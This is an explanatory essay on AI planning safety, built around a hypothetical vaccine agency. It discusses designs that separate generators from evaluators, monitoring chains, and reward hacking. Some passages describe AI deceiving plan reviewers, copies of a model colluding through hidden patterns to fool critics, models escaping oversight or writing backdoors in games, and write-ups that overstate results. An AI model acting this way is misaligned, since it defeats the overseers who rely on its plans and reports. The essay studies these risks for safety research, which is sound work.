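The agency might feel safer if the planner could only write and had no way to act. Yudkowsky debated this with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, in written conversations in 2021. Ngo suggested an AI that makes much better plans than any human but only writes them down for people to look at. Yudkowsky asked how it would select the plans. If it searches through possible futures and prints those that score well, it does the same search as an AI that acts. His example was a superintelligence that designs microscopic machines and outputs the DNA sequences for building them. He said it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the AI sends the sequences straight to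 a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email.

Yudkowsky argues that the danger comes from the work of planning, not from the kind of machine that does it. He asked people to imagine a mindless time machine that outputs whatever will lead to more paperclips. Following its instructions could still be disastrous. He contrasted this with a perfectly safe planner, a one-line program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" Its plan is both safe and useless because it took no effort to find. Finding a plan that people couldn't have made themselves requires searching through complicated facts about the world, including how people will react.

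Nate Soares, who moderated the conversations, compared a strong plan to a laser. Its parts reinforce one another instead of canceling out, and to hit a distant target it must correct for obstacles such as fog or mirrors. People who try to stop the plan or change its target are also obstacles. The vaccine agency would want a plan that survives a fire at the plant and a late shipment of vials, but stops as soon as the director says so. Soares thought this was a very unnatural thing to ask for.

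Ngo described an AI that makes plans only for hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and that such an AI might be noticeably less dangerous, but he objected that training might not produce it and that anyone could feed it the real situation as its next hypothetical. He compared building such an AI to building one that can drive red cars but not blue ones. That could be done in principle, but the first AI that learns to drive red cars will very probably be able to drive blue ones too.

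### The plan to cure cancer

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue by the LessWrong author Raemon, illustrates the argument with an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. Raemon based it on a real conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Someone asks the oracle for a plan to cure cancer. If every possible plan were ranked by how likely it is to work, most of those near the top would involve acquiring resources, because resources help with nearly everything. Most ways of acquiring them also conflict with human values, which are so complicated that few plans respect them by accident. This is true before any AI has chosen or done anything, so the difficulty must lie in finding a good plan among the others.

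Inspecting the oracle's suggestions and rejecting the unfriendly ones may not work if acceptable plans are rare. In the dialogue, Wentworth says people imagine asking for 100 plans and finding about half of them reasonable. Suppose instead that only one in 1,000 of the plans that would work is acceptable. If the oracle picks 100 of the working plans at random, there is only about a 10% chance that any of them is acceptable. Reviewers who kept going, approving every good plan and rejecting 99% of the bad ones, would still approve about ten bad plans for every good one.

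The weak point is the assumption that the planner picks plans at random. Language models learn from human writing, so the plans they suggest at first resemble plans people would make, with steps like grant applications and clinical trials. Unacceptable plans should therefore be far rarer among the model's suggestions than among all possible plans, at least until developers train the model heavily to get results.

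Ngo raised a different objection in a comment on the dialogue. He replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, since chess programs search for winning plans and harm nobody. He guessed that it also fails for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and was willing to grant that it works for the galaxy. But the argument has the same structure in every case, so it can't show where curing cancer falls. Someone suggested that danger depends on how hard a task is and how closely it involves the real world. Ngo asked why the line should lie at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level.

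In a written follow-up to his 2021 debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before any catastrophe, but he considered designing microscopic machines a different kind of problem.

### Planning skill without ambition

Ngo argued that an AI could become very good at solving problems before it became good at pursuing goals of its own. Humans evolved in a harsh world full of rivals, which rewarded the pursuit of power but hardly rewarded science. An AI trained on scientific questions would have nearly the opposite background. Ngo imagined one that runs experiments expertly for a few hours or days but loses track of what it is doing after a week or a month, because nothing in its training required a long memory.

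He also distinguished between working out how to solve a problem and working out how to manipulate the people who will carry out the solution. If training allowed only short, broad outlines of plans, an AI might spend 99% of its effort on solving the problem and 1% on manipulation. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in a system able to design microscopic machines. He also doubted that the AI would treat the two as separate activities, since both are ways for its output to affect what happens.

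In the follow-up, Ngo and Yudkowsky partly agreed about bounded tasks. Ngo wrote that most of his probability of catastrophe came from AI trained mainly by open-ended reinforcement learning, which he thought was probably a long way off because feedback on long real-world projects arrives so slowly. He was more hopeful about training that combined bounded tasks with human feedback and iterated amplification. Yudkowsky could agree with a version of this, but thought that the boundedness did "all of the work", while human feedback did little and iterated amplification nothing. If Yudkowsky is right, an agency that gives one planner its whole campaign loses the most useful safeguard at the point where the AI's search is widest.

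### What should training reward?

Developers must also decide which plans to reward, a choice that a reader of the 2021 debate described as a dilemma. If they reward plans that seem likely to succeed, however unpleasant, the AI learns to produce effective but harmful plans. If they reward only plans that look nice enough to carry out, it learns to mislead whoever reads them.

Suppose the vaccine planner's developers compare three plans:

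| Plan | People it would protect | What reviewers expect | Is it acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on volunteers and deliver to every clinic | 30 million | 30 million | Yes |
| Test on prisoners without their consent | 40 million | 40 million | No, and the reviewers can tell |
| Skip the rural clinics but promise "national delivery" | 20 million | 38 million | No, but the reviewers can't tell |

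Rewarding results favors the prisoners plan, while rewarding the reviewers' approval favors the misleading plan because they reject the prisoners plan, so the honest plan is not chosen in either case. Drexler proposes that an adviser ignore whether its advice is likely to be accepted. This would remove the motive to mislead from an AI that had adopted the proposal, but developers would have to train the AI to adopt it, and for that they still need a way to score plans.

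One proposed solution from the same discussion was to leave the AI uncertain whether its goal is the reviewers' approval or what the reviewers really want, so that it looks for a plan that scores well on both. In the example, that would be the honest plan. This works only if the goals the AI considers include an accurate version of what people want, and more ratings from the same reviewers wouldn't reveal which goal that was. Another was to call a plan manipulative if merely showing it to the operator can be expected to make the operator like later plans more. But a sound, candid plan might also do that by earning trust.

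A more hopeful argument was that good behavior should generalize as skill does. If developers reward decent plans while they can still understand them, the AI might keep producing decent plans even after developers can no longer understand them. Wentworth replied that nearly any demanding long-term reward makes an AI competent, but very few give it good aims. The AI can probably learn the process that generates the rewards, such as a panel of reviewers with predictable blind spots, at least as easily as the values the panel is trying to express.

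### Will separate services merge into one agent?

Perhaps nobody needs to build such a planner. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler expected AI to develop as a collection of services that together could do anything a general AI could, with each service delivering a bounded result using bounded resources in bounded time. (His later open agency model also separates the systems that propose plans from those that judge them.) The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who wrote a widely read summary of the report, explained why such a collection might not need a long-term planner.

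Shah's example combined a "plan maker", which thinks for an hour and writes a plan for some long-term task, with a "plan executor", which takes the unfinished plan and carries out the next step. Both are bounded, but together they could handle almost any task. Shah at first said the combination wouldn't develop the subgoals that help with nearly any aim, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown.

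Wei Dai asked why a one-hour limit would stop the plan maker from writing a plan to cure cancer that involved causing human extinction and deceiving anyone who might interfere. Shah conceded he had said the wrong thing. The dangerous subgoals would still exist, but "one level up", in the plan and not in the service that wrote it. He felt this made them easier to deal with, though he couldn't fully explain why. One advantage he mentioned was that people can read the plan or check it against a model of what humans approve of, whereas a single opaque agent might not produce a separate plan to check. This helps the vaccine agency, but it amounts to a human reviewing a finished plan, with all the difficulties that involves.

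Ngo thought the services wouldn't stay separate. His *Comments on CAIS* (Drexler's "comprehensive AI services") argues that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't divide neatly. For example, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote the essay, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. Services would also need many of the same abilities, so building those abilities once would be more efficient.

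Competition also pushes companies to trust AI with the whole plan. Ngo wrote that once a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, a company has no reason to keep the executive. It might then combine its AI systems and give them an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous.

Ngo's argument about the "overseer", a service that combines other services to do new tasks, is the most relevant to the planning regress. An overseer would need a broad understanding of the world, and its training might have to cover very long projects so that it could set up and monitor complex plans. That makes it much harder to keep bounded than a translator. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of smaller bounded services. That would leave open whether this version could compete with an undivided one, and who would arrange the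 smaller services.

Shah was closer to Ngo on this than his example suggests. He expected developers to handle any difficult task first with a structured collection of services, then replace the collection with a single trained system once they had enough data and computing power. By then they would be using new collections for still harder tasks. Drexler replied that most skills have little to do with one another, and that a service for organic chemistry, for example, rarely needs one for ancient Greek.

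Ngo and Drexler were each partly right about current AI. As Ngo expected, a single general model now translates, writes code and drafts schedules. But developers also run many copies of such models at once and give each a narrow job, which looks a lot like Drexler's services.

### How an orchestrator works

The nearest thing in ordinary use to Ngo's overseer is an orchestrator, an AI agent that divides a job among other agents and combines their results. Anthropic described one in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). When a user asks a research question, a lead agent plans how to approach it and saves the plan to memory in case the conversation grows too long for the model to hold. It then creates several subagents and gives each a part of the question. They search the web at the same time and report back. The lead agent decides whether the answers are good enough or more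 subagents are needed, and eventually writes the report. A separate agent adds the citations.

On Anthropic's internal test, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Claude Opus 4 working alone. The system also used about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat. The gain came partly from using more text, so the figure doesn't measure only good planning.

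The early failures had more to do with planning. Some lead agents created 50 subagents for a simple question. In another case, the lead agent gave vague instructions to research a shortage of computer chips. One subagent studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. In response, Anthropic's engineers had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format and clear boundaries. They also added rules to the lead agent's instructions about how many subagents to create for a question.

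People at Anthropic wrote general advice on how to divide work, and the lead agent chose the division for each question. The vaccine agency is considering the same arrangement, but with far larger consequences. If Anthropic's lead agent divides a research question badly, the user gets a poor report. The AI "principal investigator" in Stanford's virtual lab had the same role as the lead agent.

### How well does AI plan now?

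The best-known measure of progress on long tasks is the "time horizon" estimated by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour.

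A person working full time puts in roughly 2,000 hours a year. That is about 6.2 doublings above 27 hours, so models would reach that length in around 22 months if the trend continued. Even then, they would succeed at about half of the checkable tasks that take one person a year, which is far short of running a campaign that involves thousands of people and has no answer key.

A 27-hour task involves planning, since the model must decide what to try first and when to give up on an approach. But METR sets the goal and the test for success, so the result is much better evidence of how well the model plans a task than of how well it chooses which tasks are worth doing.

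METR also tested models on tasks that depend more on judgment, and they did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation is closer to the agency's problem because the designer must decide what is worth measuring before anyone can check the answer.

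Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this kind of choice more directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an evaluation in which models try to invent a training method as good as one in a recent human paper they have never seen. The human method lets an AI teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's best effort achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Two newer models did better, though they didn't fully match the human method. They already knew about it, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

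The models could run experiments but had more trouble finding an idea worth testing, which is the part that most resembles planning. However, this early version of the test used only one human method, which was a published success. Most human researchers trying to find an equally good method would probably fail too.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar split in two case studies. In each, agents had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's authors graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected the work both times.

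Companies rely on AI for research anyway. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up work at one of the leading developers. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from AI choosing what to investigate and how much from AI running the experiments faster.

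In Epoch AI's test, the models' write-ups also overstated what they had achieved. If the vaccine planner did the same, a director who relied on its progress reports could believe that a failing campaign was going well. The director could at least check those reports against information from the separate workers, such as the number of doses each clinic had received.

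## Does separating the proposing of plans from the judging of them end the regress?

The vaccine agency could make its planner less powerful by splitting the job in two. A generator would propose plans, and an evaluator (a person or another AI) would criticize, score or reject them. The generator could no longer decide alone what the agency does, and the evaluator wouldn't need to be able to write a plan. Whether this ends the regress depends on how much the evaluator controls, and therefore on where its criteria come from and how well it applies them.

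### Drexler's generate-and-test design

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler uses engineering design as an example of planning and divides it into stages. A conversational system turns the customer's words, sketches and references to earlier designs into an informal description. Another system turns that description into technical specifications, which the customer can keep refining. A loop then generates a candidate design, simulates it, scores it against the objectives and constraints, and repeats. Designs that pass and outperform the alternatives may go into use, and experience with them improves later designs.

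Much of the planning happens before the loop starts, when the request is turned into a measurable target. Suppose an official asks for a vaccine "in wide use within a year" and the system turns this into "at least 60% of adults vaccinated within 52 weeks". If fewer than 40% of adults live in rural areas, a plan that skips every rural clinic can meet the target, however many schedules the loop tests, so whoever set the target has already made one of the plan's main decisions.

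Drexler has a partial remedy. AI models of what people approve and disapprove of could ask customers about their intentions, raise concerns they might overlook, and drop options with predictably bad side effects. A model that had learned from past vaccine campaigns might well ask about cold storage. But Drexler warns that human oversight isn't enough to avoid enormous problems, because a system that gives people what they think they want can still harm them.

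He expects the parts of such a system to stick to their tasks, since off-task activity reduces efficiency and developers will select against it. That argument doesn't cover a generator that learns to exploit a flawed evaluator, because the generator's task is to get a high score from the evaluator.

### The open agency model

In 2023 Drexler extended the design to carry out plans as well as write them, and called it the open agency model. Several generative models receive the goal as a prompt and write different plans. Independent critics compare the plans to help humans choose one. Specialized agents carry it out in small steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while other systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler thinks the model best suits long projects that need many skills, such as building a factory or developing a drug.

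The design separates roles, but a single very capable model could fill all of them. As Drexler puts it, "division of labor does not imply division of competence". The generator may therefore be able to write a deceptive plan, so the design has to rely on the critics, monitors and humans to stop one.

In a discussion of *the open agency model*, a reader objected that other kinds of general AI would probably write out their plans too, and that people would still need to examine what happens inside the model. If Yudkowsky is right that the danger comes from the search for a strong plan, the generator, which does the searching, could be as dangerous as an undivided planner. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists questions on which Drexler says little, including what happens when people would rather have agents.

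Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of 27 articles, keeps the same roles but puts more weight on competition. AI systems compete to write and criticize plans, and humans choose among the plans with advice from systems that point out problems and trade-offs. Every plan includes arrangements for revising it. Drexler holds that this works even with superintelligent systems in every AI role, much as organizations have sent spacecraft to the Moon without any one person understanding everything about them.

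Drexler produced the synthesis in a similar way. The AI model Claude identified and summarized the core of the series, and he steered the revisions and edited the result. He could easily tell whether the summary was right because he had written the articles. The vaccine agency's director, by contrast, will be judging a plan for a campaign that nobody has run before.

### Critics, proofs and estimates of harm

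Three other designs give most of the judging to machines. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) propose that a language model draft a plan and a bank of critics each examine it. "Hard" critics check questions with definite answers, such as whether the dates fit together and the resources suffice. "Soft" critics, which can be language models themselves, check matters such as style and the user's preferences. A controller combines the critics' feedback into a new prompt, and the language model tries again until at least all the hard critics accept the plan. Humans take no part in this loop, but experts help build the critics' models once for each subject, and users help complete the specification once for each problem.

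The claim in the title dates from 2024 and is out of date for newer models. GPT-4 alone solved about a third of the problems in Blocks World, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required arrangement. A language model solved 82% within 15 rounds of feedback when a program called VAL checked each plan. The checks are useful even with a better planner, because any plan VAL accepts is correct according to VAL's model of the blocks.

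No single program can check everything in a vaccine campaign. Kambhampati and colleagues compare such cases to NASA mission planning, where each critic can at best certify that it has "no objection" from its own point of view, so the choice of critics matters a great deal. In a trial on travel planning, the language model listed the kinds of critic it needed, with light human supervision. If the vaccine agency did the same, the AI would help decide what its own plans are checked for. But a bank of critics can also improve between campaigns. After a batch of vaccine spoils, for example, somebody can add a storage critic to check every later plan.

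Safeguarded AI, a research program of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, aims for mathematical guarantees. It uses the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a guarantee that the AI meets the specification. The guarantee can be a proof or a limit on the probability of failure. Either way, it holds only within the world model, so it is of little use if the model is wrong.

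This approach gives the clearest answer to who checks the checker. *Provably safe systems* (2023) argues that people can leave finding the proof to a powerful AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. People then have to understand only the specification and a verifier, which could be a few hundred lines of human-written code. The chain of checkers can stop there because a person can read the whole verifier. The world model is a bigger obstacle. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes world models with formal guarantees as still challenging to construct.

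Proofs also miss some safe plans. According to *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), no fixed formal system can certify all valid behaviors once they become complex enough. This limit could lead the agency to reject a good plan, but not to approve a bad one. David Dalrymple, who led Safeguarded AI, has since adopted a humbler aim, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He now wants formal tools to help well-behaved AI systems prove things to one another and form a defensive coalition against rogue ones.

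The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio wants an evaluator with no aims of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Scientist AI, whose central component, the Predictor, estimates how likely statements are to be true. The training data separate "somebody wrote that the vaccine is safe" from "the vaccine is safe", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people say instead of imitating them. Training also never rewards the Predictor for what happens after people use a prediction, which removes one incentive to make forecasts that steer events.

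When the Predictor acts as a guardrail, it compares the odds of a particular harm if the plan goes ahead with the odds if it doesn't. Suppose the probability of a serious accident is 1% without the plan and 5% with it. The odds rise from 1:99 to 1:19, a factor of about 5.2, and the natural logarithm of that factor is about 1.65. If the agency has set the limit for this logarithm at 1, the system withholds the plan.

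Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that could cause the harm too often even behind the guardrail:

P(dangerous) ≤ *C* · *R*.

If the Predictors possible before training are grouped by how well they fit the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. As an invented example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that both quantities should be small, but they don't measure them for a real system. They expect *R* to be small because the harms they consider would take many coordinated errors, which are unlikely to arise by accident. The bound doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by missing data, deliberate misuse,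 or agents that people build around the Predictor.

The missing freezers could get past all of these evaluators:

| Design | What judges the plan | Who sets the criteria | How the freezers could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open agency | Humans, with AI critics | The humans who state the goal and choose | No critic mentions storage |
| LLM-Modulo | A bank of critics | Experts and users, with an AI's help | Nobody builds a storage critic |
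| Safeguarded AI | A verifier | Whoever writes the specification | The world model includes freezers that no longer work |
| Scientist AI | A harm-estimating Predictor | Whoever names the harms and sets the limit | Rural patients are no worse off than with no campaign |

The last case is different because no one has made a factual mistake. A guardrail that compares each plan with doing nothing can stop harmful plans, but it can't distinguish a good plan from a mediocre one.

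People can set the criteria in all four designs, so the chain of planners can end with a person. But the criteria leave much of the plan undecided. As with the one-year deadline, a test that only one plan in a million passes accounts for about 20 of the vaccine plan's 120 bits. The generator's tendencies and the evaluator's scores determine which of the plans that pass the agency gets.

### Who evaluates the evaluator?

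The agency could have another AI check its evaluator. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier account of Scientist AI, suggests that a second instance of the system could guard the first when the stakes are high. This helps with random errors, but if both instances learned from data that don't mention the broken freezers, the second will probably make the same mistake.

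*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, 2024) considers a set of theories about the world. Suppose three theories put a plan's chance of causing harm at 1%, 2% and 20%. Their average is about 8%, so an agency with a 10% limit would approve the plan. If it used the highest estimate instead, it would reject the plan. That estimate is a safe upper bound as long as one of the theories is correct, and the agency doesn't need to know which. But with enough theories, at least one will probably put the risk of any useful plan above the limit.

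A longer chain might let people supervise an AI far more capable than they are. A trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted system for the next step. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how well such chains would work. They had language models play games in which one side tries to escape oversight and the other tries to prevent it. They then gave each model an Elo rating, the kind of score used to rank chess players. A 400-point gap means the stronger player has 10-to-1 odds of winning.

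From the results, they calculated how often a chain would succeed if its first overseer's general rating was 400 points below that of the final system. They chose the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | The overseer's job | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
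| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden harmful behavior in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is barely better than the 50% expected from a coin toss. The success rates fall further as the final system gets stronger.

A chain of overseers works only if every overseer succeeds. If each of five overseers had a 90% chance of success, all five would succeed only 59% of the time. Adding overseers makes the gap at each step smaller and easier to manage, but creates more places to fail. A single step worked best in games that favor the side escaping oversight when both players are equally able.

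Some results favored overseers. As models became more capable, they got better at judging debates, while the debaters' success stayed about the same. In Mafia, skill at detecting the killer improved faster than skill at hiding. More capable models wrote more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect. Because the games were simple and the researchers told the models to be deceptive, the percentages are weak evidence about a real vaccine campaign. The results do show that adding overseers doesn't reliably make up for a large gap in ability. Someone also has to trust the first overseer without help from the rest of the chain.

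### Could the generator and evaluator collude?

A capable evaluator might decide to help the generator deceive people. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reuses part of his 2019 report, Drexler argues that designers can easily prevent this. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly, and can succeed even if some refuse to join in. A good architecture would have the opposite features for ordinary practical reasons. The agency would want several generators because they offer more ideas, and several critics because they catch more errors. It could keep most systems from communicating, train them on different information, and have each critic judge a single plan with no memory of earlier ones.

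The argument depends heavily on at least one critic defecting. If ten critics examine a misleading plan and one honest report is enough to expose it, the plan goes unexposed only if all ten stay silent. A critic whose job is to find faults has no obvious reason to stay silent. Drexler concludes that an agency could get trustworthy answers from systems it couldn't trust individually.

But the cheapest arrangement may not meet his conditions. A developer can save money by using copies of one model as generator and critics, which makes the systems as similar as possible. Limiting communication is also difficult because the generator has to give the critics its plan, which could contain a pattern that only another copy of the same model would recognize. Copies might not even need a signal, since they could reach the same decision by reasoning in the same way. Engels and colleagues mention that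 advanced debaters might collude to deceive their judge, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether their guarantees hold when several Predictors interact.

Critics can share errors without cooperating. Suppose each critic has a 50% chance of noticing that the rural clinics lack freezers. Five critics that make their mistakes independently will all miss the problem only about 3% of the time, but five copies that always make the same mistakes will all miss it half the time. Drexler's case is therefore strong against a conspiracy among very different systems, but a crowd of similar ones would protect the agency much less. One honest report also helps only if the director can tell it from the false alarms of critics that find fault with every plan.

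### What happens when the evaluator has more plans to choose from?

An honest evaluator can still go wrong if it has too many plans to choose from. Suppose its score for each plan is the plan's true quality plus a random error. The plan with the highest score is probably good, but error has probably also raised its score. If quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, on average only half of the winning plan's apparent advantage is real. Adding more plans still improves the choice in this simple case, but by less than it raises the top score. Adding plans can make the choice worse if some of them score well because of a flaw in the evaluator.

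Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. A reward model is an AI that scores answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. The researchers let one large reward model stand in for human judgment and trained smaller ones to imitate it. A language model then wrote *N* answers to the same prompt, and a small reward model picked the best. They found that the large model's score for the winning answer followed the curve

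quality = *d*(*a* − *bd*), where *d* = √(ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*).

Here *d* measures how far selection moves the results from what the language model would normally write, *a* reflects how much the evaluator helps at first, and *b* reflects how quickly its flaws offset that help. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

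The curve peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). Suppose *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.2. The peak is then at *d* = 2.5, where ln *N* is about 7.25 and *N* is about 1,400:

| Plans to choose from | *d* | True quality of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | 0.50 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | About 0 |

A quality of 0 is what the agency would get on average by taking the generator's first plan. Eight plans give more than two-thirds of the maximum benefit, and quality declines slowly after the peak. With a worse evaluator, where *b* is 0.5, quality peaks much sooner, at about six plans, and the benefit disappears by about 150. An agency facing a new virus won't know its evaluator's *b*, so it can't tell from the scores when to stop searching.

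*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies three other possible curves, in which true quality keeps rising, falls from the start, or falls at first and then rises. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) adds the amount of human preference data to the scaling law, since an evaluator's accuracy depends partly on how many examples it has learned from. There are few such examples for vaccine campaigns.

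*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect on simulated robots. At each decision, a model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and an evaluator simulated each one and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers introduced errors into the evaluator's simulation, for example by making the robot's arm respond too strongly. Across 60 tasks, using this flawed evaluator to choose among 75 candidates, instead of taking the first, raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. An accurate evaluator raised it to 49.8%.

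The flawed evaluator therefore helped on average, but it made some results much worse. In a banana-placing task, the share of attempts that broke a safety rule rose from 40% with five candidates to 80% with 50. Khattar and colleagues picked that example to illustrate the problem, but they found a similar pattern across a larger group of tasks. When they allowed only actions that the evaluator predicted to be safe, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe action rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. No rule that relied on the evaluator's predictions alone could have removed those actions, because it had predicted that all of them were safe. A vaccine agency that asked for more plans could likewise become more likely to pick one with a flaw that its evaluator can't detect.

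Several remedies help somewhat. The robot researchers chose randomly among the candidates, favoring those with higher scores, so that a single overestimate mattered less. For one kind of error, this raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0%, but no single setting worked best for every kind. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that combining several evaluators reduces the problem without eliminating it. That limit also applies to Drexler's diverse critics. The paper proposes more pessimistic scoring as a remedy that requires less computation.

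These results limit how much of the planning an evaluator can do just by choosing. Picking one of 1,400 plans supplies about 10.5 of the vaccine plan's 120 bits, or 9%. To supply half, the evaluator would have to choose from about 10¹⁸ plans. With *b* at 0.2, the formula then gives a quality of about −1.7, which is worse than taking the first plan, although no one has tested anywhere near that many. An evaluator can contribute more by explaining its objections, but it then gradually becomes the plan's author, as a director does by giving reasons for each refusal, so if the evaluator is an AI, the agency has an AI planner again.

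## Is a plan easier to judge than to write?

Giving the judging to a separate evaluator makes most sense if judging is the easier job. It clearly is for some problems, such as the logic puzzle 3-SAT, which has a row of switches and a list of conditions. Each condition names three switches and requires at least one of them to be in the right position, for example "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 17 is on". A puzzle with 100 switches has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 10³⁰. But testing one setting against 400 conditions takes at most 1,200 looks at a switch.

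P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed solution. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same, but most researchers believe that finding a solution is harder than checking one. A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was that the time needed to solve the hardest 3-SAT puzzles grows exponentially with the number of switches. AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in October 2026, so the gap between finding and checking is smaller than many had assumed, though it may still be huge. Factoring is another example of this gap. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) points out that if someone multiplies two 1,000-digit prime numbers, recovering them from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

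### A proof that nobody has read

Yudkowsky allowed in his debate with Ngo that an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before any catastrophe. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. Alpöge guided the approach but reported that Claude was far ahead by the end. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no paper for people to read, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

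Checking it took about a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report confirming that the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, that the code compiles and proves that exact statement, and that several independent checkers accept the proof. The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it. Rubinstein separately reported compiling all 175,187 files without an error in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

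Understanding the proof is taking much longer. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a guide for human readers. By November 22 the guide had reached 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove. Ordinary mathematical prose doesn't come with a certificate either. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a colleague's human-written, 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis. Torres notes that readers using AI reported problems in the draft within hours.

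So people can safely rely on work that none of them understands, at least in mathematics. They could do so here because they had agreed on an exact statement of what they wanted, a machine could check whether the proof established it, and nothing else about the proof mattered, since a clumsy proof of a true theorem does no harm.

### What a vaccine plan lacks

Nobody can write "a good vaccine campaign" in Lean. The agency could formalize parts of what it wants, such as a deadline and a budget, but a program would then check the plan only against those parts and miss whatever the agency had left out. Specifying the goal is hard even for much smaller jobs. Someone who pays a contractor for part of an app can in principle use formal tools to check the code, but stating exactly what the code should do may take as much work as writing it.

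A plan is also harder to judge than a proof about prime numbers because people can react to the plan. Suppliers of vials may raise their prices once they learn that the agency needs enough for 500 million doses, and people who spread rumors about the vaccine may change their story after reading the agency's leaflets. Because of such reactions, an evaluator can be right about the plan in January and wrong by March.

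Some effects appear only after the harm is done. Suppose the vaccine seriously injures one person in 100,000. If half of the 30,000 trial volunteers receive it, there is about an 86% chance that it will seriously injure none of them. If the agency then gives 500 million people one dose each, it should expect 5,000 serious injuries, and the campaign will be the first test large enough to reveal the problem.

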